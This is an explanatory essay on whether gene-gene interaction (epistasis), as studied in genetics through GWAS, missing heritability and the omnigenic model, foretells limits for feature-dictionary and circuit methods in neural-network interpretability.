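# Does an epistasis problem limit circuit-level understanding of neural networks?

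## Epistasis, feature dictionaries and the argument that connects them

Epistasis occurs when one gene's effect depends on which variants are present at other genes. Geneticists have argued about it for more than a century, partly because a natural way to study a complicated system is to find out what each part does separately and add up the results, which gives the wrong answer if the parts interact.

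Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks, extract millions of candidate parts from a large model and hope to combine them into explanations of what the model does. Geneticists compiled a similar catalogue of parts first, and their experience may be a warning. Readers need the basic terms of both fields to judge whether it is.

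### Loci, variants and traits

A genome is an organism's complete DNA sequence. A locus is a position in the genome where people can differ, and the versions that occur there are called variants, or alleles. People inherit one copy of most of the genome from each parent, so a person can carry zero, one or two copies of a given variant. A trait is any characteristic of the organism that one wants to explain, such as height, hair colour or whether a person has diabetes.

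A genome-wide association study (GWAS) scans many people's genomes for variants statistically associated with a trait. For each variant, researchers compare people who carry more or fewer copies and test whether the trait differs by more than chance would produce. These studies have found thousands of associated variants, and the overwhelming majority of the associations involve a single locus, according to *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*. An associated variant may not be a cause, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together and one with no effect on the trait can show up in the scan if it sits near one that has an effect. Testing variants one at a time can also miss effects that depend on combinations of them, as Kay (2026) explains in *Epistasis, the sly genetic tag team behind some heart disease*.

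### Bateson's epistasis and Fisher's

The biologist William Bateson introduced the word "epistatic" in 1909 for cases where a variant at one locus masks the effect of a variant at another. Coat color in Labrador retrievers is the usual classroom example. The B locus affects whether a dog's dark pigment is black or brown, and the E locus affects whether that pigment gets into the fur at all.

| | At least one E | Two copies of e |
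|---|---|---|
| **At least one B** | Black coat | Yellow coat |
| **Two copies of b** | Chocolate coat | Yellow coat |

The B locus has no visible effect on the coat in the right-hand column, though it still affects the colour of exposed skin. Breeders can see this masking in their litters. If two black dogs each carry one B, one b, one E and one e, their puppies should average nine black to three chocolate to four yellow. Without masking, there would be four coat colours in the ratio 9:3:3:1.

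Masking in this sense has a direction, since E hides B but B does not hide E. Cordell (2002), in *Epistasis*, a review of the competing definitions, points out how easily the direction gets lost. If a disease requires a predisposing variant at both of two loci, a person who lacks either one is unaffected by the other, so each locus masks the other. If either locus can cause the disease alone, geneticists traditionally see no epistasis, because the loci are separate routes to the same illness. Yet once a person is ill by one route, nobody can observe the effect of the other, so Bateson's definition, read literally, would count this as epistasis too. Cordell objects that masking means little until someone specifies what counts as an "effect" and what counts as "independence".

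The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave the term a different sense in 1918: a deviation from additivity in a population. Effects are additive when their joint size equals the sum of their separate sizes. A stripped-down version of the model that geneticists fit looks like this:

y = m + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + i·x₁x₂

Here y is the trait, x₁ is 1 for people who carry a variant at the first locus and 0 for everyone else, and x₂ does the same for the second locus. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the variants' separate effects, m is the average trait value for people with neither variant, and i is the extra effect in people with both. If i is zero, there is no epistasis in Fisher's sense.

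Epistasis can be present in Bateson's sense but absent in Fisher's. In a kennel where no dog carries the e variant, the biology of Labrador pigment is unchanged, but a statistician would find no interaction between the loci because E does not vary. Fisher's quantity depends on how common the variants are in the population and on the scale used to measure the trait. The geneticist Reginald Punnett noticed at once, in a review of Fisher's paper, that the two definitions were not equivalent, and *Link Functions in Multi-Locus Genetic Models* still argues that the shared word has blurred them. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* defines epistasis more broadly as the context-dependence of a mutation's effect, which generalises Bateson's idea and fits with Fisher's. This broad definition is the easiest to apply to systems without genes.

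### Putting a number on an interaction

The size of an interaction between two parts comes from three measurements. Alter part A alone and record the change in the outcome, d_A. Alter part B alone and record d_B. Then alter both and record d_AB. The pairwise interaction is

E_AB = d_AB − d_A − d_B

An invented plant normally grows to 100 cm. It reaches 98 cm with gene A disabled and 95 cm with gene B disabled, so d_A = −2 and d_B = −5. If the effects were additive, it would reach 93 cm with both disabled, but it reaches only 60 cm. Then d_AB = −40, and E_AB = −40 + 2 + 5 = −33. Of the 40 cm lost, 33 cm are lost only when both genes are disabled, so testing each gene alone would not have revealed them.

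Now suppose instead that the plant with both genes disabled reaches 95 cm, the same height as with only B disabled. Then d_AB = −5 and E_AB = +2. Disabling A has no further effect once B is disabled, which is the masking Bateson described. When masking is complete, the interaction always equals the masked effect with its sign reversed.

Fisher's coefficient i is closely related to E_AB, but the plant experiment holds everything else fixed, while i is an average over whatever else the people in the sample carry.

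Three parts can also interact in a way that no pair accounts for. To find the three-way interaction, subtract from the joint effect everything the smaller groups predict:

E_ABC = d_ABC − (d_A + d_B + d_C) − (E_AB + E_AC + E_BC)

Interactions among three or more parts are higher-order interactions, and the same subtraction extends to groups of any size.

### Features, dictionaries and circuits

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training. When the model processes text, each layer of the chain produces a list of numbers, its activations, and each number belongs to one neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which is why researchers moved on from the hope that each neuron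 would stand for one concept.

Researchers turned to features, which are directions or units in a network's activations that they treat as single meaningful elements. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and an input can contain more or less of it. Usage of "feature" also varies. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to predict a concept and to causally affect that concept's expression. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a purely geometric object and leaves the object's meaning as a question for experiment.

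Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Only a limited number of directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular, with some interference between the features they represent. Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models, and neurons could respond this way for other reasons.

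To get the features back out, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features out of many. If h is the list of activations, the SAE looks for a dictionary D and a list of feature strengths z such that

h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero.

Standard training penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the total size of the entries in z. The columns of D are the features, and D has more columns than h has entries. A transcoder applies the same idea to a step of computation, using a few active features to predict the output of one network component from its input. Both methods produce a feature dictionary, and the largest dictionaries contain millions of features.

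A feature dictionary lists parts without showing how they work together. Barez and colleagues call features "units of analysis rather than complete explanations". To learn how the parts work together, researchers look for a circuit, a set of network parts and their connections said to carry out a behaviour. The parts can be whole components of the model or single features.

Researchers use two kinds of experiment to test whether a component matters. In ablation, they remove or neutralise the component, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and see what changes. In activation patching, they replace the component's activation with its value from another input. For example, they might run a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, substitute one component's activation from a sentence about the Colosseum, and check whether the answer shifts from Paris towards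 Rome. If it does, that component carries some information about which landmark the sentence mentions.

### Matching the parts

The comparison pairs each genetic term with one from interpretability.

| Genome | Network |
|---|---|
| Locus | Feature |
| Trait | Behaviour |
| Association of a variant with a trait | Activation of a feature alongside some kind of text or output |
| Gene knockout | Ablation |
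| Causal pathway | Circuit |

Some rows fit better than others. A locus is a place in a molecule, and its position doesn't depend on which study finds it, whereas a feature depends partly on the method used to find it. Barez and colleagues note that when researchers train the same kind of SAE on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. Traits and behaviours match more closely, since both are what the system ends up doing.

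Association and activation both provide correlational evidence. Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability findings by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes whether A correlates with B from whether changing A changes B. A feature's label usually comes from reading the passages on which the feature is most active, and a good label predicts when the feature will be active on new text. This is a correlation, like a GWAS result. However, a GWAS links a variant to the trait, the final outcome in the causal chain, while this kind of label links a feature to the input. A closer counterpart to a GWAS would be a study of which activations correlate with the model's refusals to answer, for example.

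Knockout and ablation are the closest pair, because in each the experimenter disables a part and observes the effect. Both can also be done on two parts at once. Kay describes how the laboratory of Euan Ashley, a professor of medicine at Stanford, followed up a statistical search for interacting genes behind the thickening of heart muscle, which had pointed to three genes. The team used small pieces of RNA to switch them off in pairs in lab-grown heart cells, then photographed the cells as they flowed past a high-speed camera. Switching off any two of the three genes significantly reduced the cells' enlargement.

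In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) did the equivalent inside neural networks and called E_AB "pairwise epistasis". One of their networks, DNABERT-2, is trained on DNA, but the epistasis is between parts of the network. They measured the network's loss, its error at filling in hidden stretches of sequence, before and after setting rows of its weights to zero. Removing one row raised the loss by only 0.0218 and removing another raised it by only 0.0064, so each seemed almost useless when tested alone. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, which makes the interaction 2.0118.

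Tzanakakis and colleagues found something closer to masking in a small language model, SmolLM2-1.7B. Removing one row of weights raised the loss by 287.2%, removing another on its own raised it by 2.2%, and removing both raised it by only 2.1%. Because the result was odd, they repeated the measurements with separately written code and got identical values. They present both cases as proof that such interactions exist in particular models, and make no claim about how common they are. Both cases also involved rows of weights, and features from a dictionary might behave differently.

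### The argument in steps

With the terms matched, the worry about interpretability can be written as an argument:

1. Geneticists compiled large catalogues of loci associated with traits, and these catalogues did not readily yield the causal pathways behind the traits.
2. Interactions between loci were a reason for this.
3. The parts of neural networks interact in a similar way.
4. So feature dictionaries will not scale into explanations of what networks do.

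The steps of the argument come from separate literatures, and someone who states one may not accept the others. The first step is a claim about the history of genetics. It would be false if the catalogues did lead to pathways, or if geneticists never needed pathways for their goals.

Cordell gives the mechanism for the second premise. If one locus alters or masks the effect of another, a study has less power to detect the masked locus, and their joint effect is harder to work out. *Link Functions in Multi-Locus Genetic Models* reports a wide belief that neglect of epistasis explains both the failure to find new disease associations and poor prediction from known loci. That belief could be mistaken, because there are rival explanations. Cordell's list of complications includes the number of contributing loci, the influence of environment, and variants that cause disease in only some of their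 carriers. The second premise could therefore be false even if the first is true.

The third premise has some support from how networks are built. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, components add their outputs to a shared running total, but later components apply nonlinear functions to that total, which can make features interact. Even a single unit can produce an interaction if, for example, it outputs the total minus 1 when the result is positive, and zero otherwise. When two features contribute 1 each, the unit outputs 1. Removing either feature, or both, reduces the output to 0, a change of −1. If the effects were additive, removing both would change the output by −2, so the interaction is +1. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) argues that interaction terms are likely widespread in interpretability settings, and that research so far has implicitly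 assumed components can be explained in a modular fashion. For the premise to hold, the interactions would also have to be large enough, and of the right kind, to cause the trouble that the second premise attributes to them in genetics.

The fourth step is an inference by analogy, and it can fail even if the first three steps are true. Nobody can switch off arbitrary combinations of genes in living people to see how their height changes, but an interpretability researcher can run the same prompt through the same network as many times as the budget allows, removing different parts each time.

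## What genetics learned after it located the loci

Geneticists cannot observe how the same person would have developed without a particular gene, so for most of the past two decades they have recruited more people for their studies. Height is the best example of what these larger studies achieved. It is easy to measure and strongly inherited, and studies have found more associations with common variants for height than for any other human trait.

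### From 54 loci to 12,111 variants

The first three GWAS of height, with more than 50,000 people in total, found 54 loci that together explained about 5% of the variation in height. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* calls this "very discouraging". In 2010 a consortium with over 180,000 participants found 180 loci that explained about 10% of the variation, while twin studies put the heritability of height at around 80%, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*.

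Progress was slow because the effects are tiny. Suppose each copy of a variant adds 1 mm to a person's height, and the variant makes up half of all copies at its locus. It contributes 0.5 mm² to a total variance of around 4,200 mm² (a standard deviation of 65 mm), or about 0.012%. A GWAS runs about a million tests, so researchers accept only associations that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tries. With average luck, a study needs roughly 250,000 people for a variant this weak to reach that threshold.

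Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, pooled 281 studies with 5.4 million participants and found 12,111 variants independently associated with height. They also ran earlier and smaller datasets through the same method, so the counts are comparable. All rows but the last cover people of European ancestry.

| People, at most | Independent variants | Share of the genome close to one |
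|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1,632,839 | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |
| 5,314,291 (all ancestries) | 12,111 | 21.6% |

The largest studies were still finding new variants, but mostly near ones already known. The segments of DNA around the 12,111 variants account for nearly all the influence that common variants have on height in people of European ancestry, so the map of common variants is close to complete for that group. A score that adds up the separate effects of these variants, with no interaction terms, accounts for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. It accounts for much less in other groups, with only about 10% in people of predominantly African ancestry.

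### Missing heritability

The narrow-sense heritability of a trait is the share of its variance that additive genetic effects account for:

h² = V_A / V_P

V_A is the variance due to additive effects and V_P is the total variance of the trait. Researchers traditionally estimate h² without looking at DNA, by measuring how much more alike close relatives are than distant ones. The gap between the 10% explained by known loci and the 80% estimated from twin studies became known as "missing heritability". *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* lists possible explanations, including common variants with effects too weak to detect, rare variants that the genotyping technology missed, epistasis, and inflated heritability estimates.

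Epistasis is an unusual explanation for missing heritability, because it can create a gap that no newly discovered variant would fill. Siblings share half of their variable DNA on average, so additive effects contribute ½V_A to their resemblance. An interaction between two loci counts only if the siblings share both, so pairwise interactions contribute about a quarter of their variance. Take a trait with a total variance of 1, of which 0.4 is additive and 0.2 comes from pairwise interactions. The siblings' resemblance is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. A researcher who assumes that all effects are additive doubles this and reports a heritability of 0.5. A perfect GWAS would find only 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 would still appear to be missing.

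*An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) attributes most of the gap to common variants whose effects are too small to pass the significance threshold. Statisticians can estimate the combined influence of these variants without identifying any of them. They compare people who are not close relatives and test whether pairs who share slightly more DNA also have slightly more similar traits.

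In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated heritability from the complete genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Earlier studies had mostly relied on common variants, but this one included 40 million variants, some as rare as one in 10,000 chromosome copies. Averaged over 34 traits, the variants captured about 88% of the narrow-sense heritability estimated from relatives in the same database, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare ones 20. For 15 traits, the two estimates did not differ significantly. For height, the estimate was 0.709 from the genomes and 0.882 from relatives. The gap was larger for telomere length (the length of the protective caps on chromosomes), at 0.127 from the genomes and 0.377 from relatives.

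Estimating how much heritability genetic variants explain in total is easier than identifying the variants responsible. The individual variants that Wainschtein and colleagues identified accounted, on average, for 31% of the heritability from common variants and 11% of the heritability from rare ones.

They offer several candidates for the remaining 12%, including still rarer variants, long rearrangements of DNA, the 8% or so of the genome that their reference sequence lacked, and non-additive effects that inflated the estimates from relatives. They had tried to remove this last source. For most traits, their model of the resemblance between two relatives who share a fraction π of their DNA was

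resemblance = π·V_A + π²·V_NA

The second term, V_NA, covers non-additive effects and shrinks faster than the first as relatives become more distant, so the model can separate the two. However, V_NA also includes the effects of any shared environment that correlates with relatedness, so its size does not measure epistasis. For height, the second term instead described the tendency of tall people to marry each other, so the height estimate does not account separately for interactions.

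The 12% may be partly an illusion. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a blog post, argues that kinship-based estimates of heritability include an unknown amount of environmental influence, and that three newer methods agree on a narrow-sense heritability of about 30% across traits. Wainschtein and colleagues estimated 28% from sequenced genomes. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that both sides of the dispute accept the sequencing study but disagree about what it resolved.

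### Why a hit is not a mechanism

By this point geneticists could predict height fairly well and had located most of the common variants associated with it, but they still did not know what most of those variants did.

Part of the difficulty is linkage, the joint inheritance of neighbouring variants. Boyle and colleagues estimated that 62% of all common variants show some association with height, but only about 3.8% of variants have any causal effect on it. It is similarly hard to tell which genes and tissues matter. *Integrating multi-omics and multi-context QTL data with GWAS reveals the genetic architecture* gives the example of a locus where variants influence both gene activity and protein levels in two tissues. Only one of these four quantities affects the trait, but all four appear to matter if researchers test them one at a time.

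Even when researchers know the right variant, it usually lies outside the parts of the genome that encode proteins. In Wainschtein and colleagues' data, coding variants accounted for about 17.5% of the heritability that the genomes captured, and non-coding variants for the rest. A variant that changes a protein at least identifies the gene, whereas a non-coding variant presumably alters the activity of a gene that may not be the nearest one. Up to 31% of the height variants lie more than 50,000 DNA letters from any gene.

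The effect may also appear only in certain cells. Boyle and colleagues note that known links between variants and gene activity explain only a modest fraction of GWAS hits, perhaps because many variants act only in specific cell types or under specific conditions, such as during an immune response. A laboratory that studies other cells will miss the effect, and it might miss it even in the right cells because the effects are so small. In an earlier study, the median effect of the significant height variants was 1.43 mm.

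Some loci also contain many separate signals. Near *ACAN*, a gene in which mutations cause short stature, Yengo and colleagues found 25 within 100,000 DNA letters of one another. They think the most likely explanation is many distinct causal variants, and they call identifying the responsible genes and mechanisms "a key bottleneck". *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* adds that the mechanism often remains unclear even after researchers have assigned a variant to a gene.

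Genetics has done better at identifying broad categories of biological process. Yengo and colleagues found that a sample of about 250,000 people was enough to identify the kinds of process involved in height, and that samples twenty times larger gave the same ones. So a GWAS can show early on that skeletal growth genes matter. That is loosely a pathway, but it is far from explaining which variant changes which gene and how that makes someone taller.

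### What it took to resolve one locus

In 2007 GWAS tied obesity to a cluster of variants inside the gene *FTO*. Researchers guessed that the variants changed *FTO* itself and spent years studying that gene's role in body weight. In 2015 a team led by Melina Claussnitzer and Manolis Kellis traced the association to two other genes, *IRX3* and *IRX5*, which lie at least hundreds of thousands of DNA letters away.

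The team first compared maps of DNA activity across many tissues and found that the region acts as a strong switch in the cells that develop into fat cells. They then looked for distant genes that the region could touch when the DNA folds, and checked which of these had different activity in people with and without the risk variants. Only *IRX3* and *IRX5* met both criteria. Comparing sequences across species helped the team narrow the cluster of variants to a single letter, where the risk version breaks a binding site for a protein that normally represses the two genes. When the genes are too active, developing fat cells store energy instead of burning it as heat. Finally, the team edited that letter in cells from people who carried the risk version, which reduced the activity of both genes and restored the cells' ability to burn energy.

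Explaining one locus took eight years and several kinds of experiment. As Boyle and colleagues point out, obesity also involves the brain, so the fat-cell mechanism may be only one of the routes. The obstacles were linkage, a non-coding variant, a misleading nearest gene and an unknown cell type, and the team overcame them without needing to discover an interaction with another locus.

### Core genes and peripheral genes

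Boyle and colleagues suspected that most hits may have no informative explanation of this kind. Geneticists had expected the genes behind a disease to cluster in a few relevant pathways. Instead, the heritability of schizophrenia, rheumatoid arthritis and Crohn's disease was spread across categories of genes roughly in proportion to their size. For all three diseases, the largest category, genes for proteins that bind to other proteins, contributed the most. Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants have independent causal effects on height.

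One explanation is the omnigenic model, in which a modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. All the other genes active in the relevant cells are peripheral, and affect the trait by altering the activity of core genes through the cell's regulatory network. This network is so well connected that nearly every active gene is within a few steps of a core gene. Peripheral genes have weak effects, but may outnumber core genes by a hundred to one. If 100 core genes each contribute 20 times as much heritability as each of 10,000 peripheral genes, the peripheral genes still account for 83% of the total.

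It is tempting to read this as a theory of epistasis, since everything in it is connected to everything else. But connection is not interaction. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, turned the idea into a formal model, and *Twelve years of GWAS discoveries for osteoporosis and related traits* notes that the model treats the trait as a linear function of each core gene's activity. In simplified form, the effect of a peripheral gene x is a sum over core genes c:

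effect of x = Σ_c (effect of x on the activity of c) × (effect of c's activity on the trait)

If two peripheral genes' effects on each core gene also add, then changing both genes changes the trait by the sum of their separate effects, and E_AB is zero. A trait could therefore depend on thousands of genes in a complex network without any epistasis.

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) answered several early critics of the model by name in *The Omnigenic Model*. Nancy Cox and Barbara Franke had said that the word "polygenic" already covered the idea, and Boyle and colleagues replied that people use that word for anything from 20 genes upwards. Cox and others also asked what a core gene is. Boyle and colleagues had left this open, and now suggested defining core genes as the smallest set of genes whose variants and activity, once known, make those of all other genes irrelevant to the trait. This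 definition is clean but hard to apply, because it requires measuring every core gene in the right cells. Liu and colleagues' model instead defines a core gene as one whose product affects the trait directly, rather than through the regulation of another gene.

Xin He wanted more data on long-range connections in cells and suggested that variants might shift the overall state of a cell without acting through particular core genes. Boyle and colleagues agreed that this was possible and that data were scarce. Elliot Gershon and Ney Alliey-Rodriguez suggested that a diagnosis such as schizophrenia may combine several diseases, which would make its genetics look more complicated than it is. That is probably true of some diagnoses, but *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* found that even the blood level of a single chemical, urate, can involve a huge number of variants.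 Francis McMahon thought the original paper too gloomy about GWAS. Boyle and colleagues conceded that many of the top hits probably are core genes, and that follow-up work on some had taught biologists a good deal.

### Recovering pathways by disabling genes

If the missing piece is the network, one remedy is to measure it. *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (Ota, Spence and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of data to do this. The first is UK Biobank data on the effects of rare variants that completely disable a gene. Unlike a typical GWAS hit, such a variant identifies the gene it affects. Its effect also shows whether losing that gene raises or lowers the trait.

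The other data came from Perturb-seq, in which researchers turn down one gene per cell across many cells and then measure the activity of the other genes in each cell. An earlier team had done this for nearly 10,000 genes in K562, a line of leukaemia cells that resemble the precursors of red blood cells. Ota and colleagues therefore chose to study traits of red blood cells, mainly the average amount of haemoglobin per cell.

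The analysis started with *HBA1*, a gene for a component of haemoglobin. If turning down a gene x reduces the activity of *HBA1*, people with a disabled copy of x should have less haemoglobin per cell. The predicted correlation held across 9,498 genes. Of the ten genes whose loss most affected haemoglobin per cell, seven measurably changed *HBA1* activity in the cells, all in the predicted direction.

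Ota and colleagues then grouped genes that rise and fall together into 60 "programs" and built a graph from genes to programs to the trait. Three processes dominated the graph: haemoglobin synthesis, the cell cycle (the steps by which a cell grows and divides) and autophagy (the breakdown by a cell of its own components). The graph correctly predicted the direction of effect for 43 of the 59 top genes, whereas guessing would get about half of them right. The result held up for genes that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

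The gene *SUPT5H* shows what the graph adds to a list of associations. Its loss has one of the largest effects on the trait, and the graph shows why: the gene promotes haemoglobin synthesis and restrains both the cell cycle and autophagy, and all three influences increase haemoglobin per cell. In Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, Jonathan Pritchard, who co-led the study, says that these influences "together have a synergistic effect". Strictly, synergy would mean that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, but the graph only requires that the effects have the same direction. Ota and colleagues describe a regulator's effect as a sum over pathways, and they recovered a good part of a causal pathway without measuring any interactions.

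The method did not work for other blood cells such as lymphocytes, so each trait needs data from a suitable type of cell. Ordinary GWAS hits also gave a weaker signal than the disabling variants. The usual analysis of Perturb-seq data measures total effects, so it cannot by itself distinguish a gene that acts directly on *HBA1* from one that acts through five intermediaries. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* describes a newer method intended to separate direct from indirect effects.

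### Drug targets without pathways

Drug developers have used the catalogues without waiting for any of this. Only about 10% of clinical programmes end in an approved drug. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a drug mechanism with support from human genetics is 2.6 times as likely to succeed as one without.

This logic requires knowing which gene affects the disease and in which direction, but not the steps in between. *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* explains that a natural variant can mimic a drug's effect on its target, so people who carry the variant have in effect been taking a weak version of the drug all their lives. One example is *HMGCR*, the gene for the enzyme that statins block. According to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, GWAS linked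 this locus to cholesterol after statins had been developed, so an association study could have suggested the target to someone who knew nothing of the biochemistry.

Minikel and colleagues found that the advantage of genetic support grows with confidence about which gene is responsible, but hardly depends on the size of the variant's effect. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) likewise found that approval was more than twice as likely where the causal gene was clear. These findings fit the fact that a drug can affect a gene much more strongly than a common variant does, which helps only if the drug targets the right gene.

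*Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that the earlier studies looked back at drugs whose developers had not necessarily chosen the target for genetic reasons, so it is less certain how much a company would gain by choosing targets on genetic evidence. Still, the first premise needs narrowing. The catalogues were slow to produce mechanisms, but they were useful for prediction and for choosing drug targets well before the mechanisms were known.

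### How much of the shortfall was epistasis?

Epistasis probably explains little of the missing heritability. Variants with small additive effects filled most of the gap, so geneticists did not need epistasis to explain why their early loci accounted for so little heritability. Epistasis is one of several candidates for the 12% that remains on average. Genes may still interact often. Narrow-sense heritability excludes interactions by definition, and an additive model can fit a population well even when the genes depend on one another.

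Yengo and colleagues' height score gives another rough bound on how much interactions between genes matter. The score is less accurate for people of African ancestry than for people of European ancestry, and differences in linkage and in how common the variants are could explain up to about 84% of that loss. The rest could come from interactions between genes, interactions between genes and environment, and differences in heritability.

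The causes of the slow progress on mechanisms are harder to separate, and none of these studies estimates how much each contributed. But linkage, non-coding variants, unknown target genes, unknown cell types and tiny effects would have slowed the search even if every effect in the genome were additive. The *FTO* team and Ota and colleagues also succeeded without having to work out how loci interact. The second premise therefore looks wrong if it means that epistasis was the main cause. That weakens the case for expecting the same trouble in neural networks, where researchers do not have to infer from inheritance patterns which of two neighbouring components matters.

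A weaker version of the premise could still be true, because these methods would have missed many interactions. Ota and colleagues used only cells with a single gene turned down, and nobody has experimentally tested the roughly 73 million pairs among the height variants. Ota and colleagues may have missed interactions among the autophagy genes, for example. Genes that regulate autophagy affected haemoglobin, but the genes in the autophagy program itself had no detectable average effect. Many of the genes in the program help to build the autophagosome, the structure that carries material away to be broken down, and Ota and colleagues suggest that its components can partly substitute for one another. If so, turning down any one of these genes would do little, but turning down several might do a lot, as with the two genes of the invented plant.

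## Why the measured size of an interaction depends on population and scale

The share of a trait's variance that comes from interactions between genes depends on the population as well as on how the genes work. The same genes, working in the same way, can give a share of 5% in one population and 82% in another. The share also depends on the scale used to measure the trait, so the amount of epistasis is only defined for a given population and scale.

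### Two variants that do nothing alone

Suppose a trait appears only in people who carry both of two variants. With x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, the trait is

y = x₁x₂

Adding either variant alone changes nothing, and adding both changes y from 0 to 1, so E_AB = 1. The mechanism is pure interaction.

Now suppose each variant occurs in a fraction p of people, independently of the other. A fraction p² of people have the trait, so its variance is p²(1 − p²). A researcher who tests the first variant on its own finds the trait in none of the non-carriers and in a fraction p of the carriers, namely those who also carry the second variant. The first variant therefore appears to have an effect of p. Since x₁ has a variance of p(1 − p), this effect accounts for p² × p(1 − p) of the trait's variance, and the second variant accounts for as much again. The additive share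 of the variance is

2p³(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p²)] = 2p / (1 + p)

| Frequency of each variant (p) | People with the trait | Additive share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 18% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 95% | 5% |

The interaction nearly vanishes in the bottom row because almost everyone without the trait lacks just one of the variants. An additive model can describe these people well by subtracting the trait's value for the missing variant. It fails badly only for the 1% of people who lack both variants, because it subtracts that value twice. E_AB is 1 in every row because it measures the effect of changing the genes, which does not depend on how common each combination is.

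The curve is different for other mechanisms. In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) considered a trait that is high when two loci match and low when they differ. The additive share of its genetic variance is 88% when the variants have a frequency of 0.1, and zero at 0.5. Inferring the mechanism from a variance share therefore requires already knowing a good deal about both the mechanism and the frequencies.

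### Why additive variance dominates

Hill and colleagues wanted to explain why additive effects typically account for over half of the genetic variance in a trait, and often for nearly all of it, even though molecular biology is full of genes that depend on one another. Part of their evidence came from 86 traits in Australian twins. The average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins, exactly twice the 0.29 for fraternal twins. Additive effects predict this ratio, since fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variation that identical twins share. Pairwise interactions would push the ratio above two, and a shared upbringing would push it below two. These influences could cancel, but Hill and colleagues thought it unlikely that they did so exactly. *Open problems in human trait genetics* also treats twin data as strong evidence for the additive model, and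 cites a meta-analysis of virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012.

Hill and colleagues propose an explanation based on variant frequencies. New mutations start out rare, and most are lost by chance while a few spread to nearly everyone. Without selection, a population therefore contains many variants with frequencies near 0 or 1 and fewer in between. They averaged over this distribution for several mechanisms, including the two-variant case above, adapted to organisms with two copies of each gene so that one copy of the variant at each locus is enough. The additive share in that case is 57% when every variant has a frequency of one half, and 76% under the more realistic distribution. In a standard model of a ten-enzyme metabolic pathway with two variable enzymes, the share was between 84% and 88%.

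The averages are high because the frequencies that make the interaction share large also tend to make the total variance small. For example, a trait might depend on two separate x₁x₂ pairs of variants, one with p = 0.1 and the other with p = 0.9. Interaction accounts for 82% of the rare pair's variance, but that pair contributes only 6% of the trait's genetic variance. The additive share for the whole trait is 90%.

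The result has exceptions. If any one of a hundred genes is enough to produce a trait, the additive share is close to zero at every frequency Hill and colleagues tried. They doubt that many real traits work this way, because siblings would then hardly resemble each other.

Hill and colleagues also looked for a test of this prediction in maize. When breeders cross two inbred lines, the variants in the offspring have frequencies of one half, so non-additive variance should be more visible. The additive share was 0.50 in such crosses and 0.57 in ordinary maize populations. Hill and colleagues call the results inconclusive because the difference, though in the predicted direction, is small. The comparison also concerns dominance, an interaction between the two copies of a single gene, so it does not directly test the prediction for epistasis.

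### Additive variance without additive mechanisms

Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred*, accept this arithmetic but dispute the inference that genes must act mostly additively. The standard analysis fits additive effects first and assigns only the leftover variance to interactions. To show how much the result depends on this order, Huang and Mackay reversed it. Using data on the height of 5,497 people, they paired variants at random and fitted the products of the pairs first. By their estimate, the random pairs explained a substantial fraction of the variation in height, more than additive effects did in the standard analysis. This model fitted well even though random pairs do not describe how genes affect height, so the good fit of an additive model is not evidence that genes act additively.

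With two variants, the symmetry is exact. The squared correlation between x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ is 2p/(1 + p), so each explains that fraction of the other's variance. At p = 0.5, an additive model explains 67% of the variance of a purely interacting trait, and a single interaction term explains the same share for a purely additive trait.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hill and colleagues distinguish between what genes do and how variance divides up, and they accept that real interactions may be common but hidden in the variance by allele frequencies. Huang and Mackay want to keep using additive variance to predict how closely relatives resemble each other and how a population responds to selection. Neither paper supports inferring a mechanism from a share of the variance.

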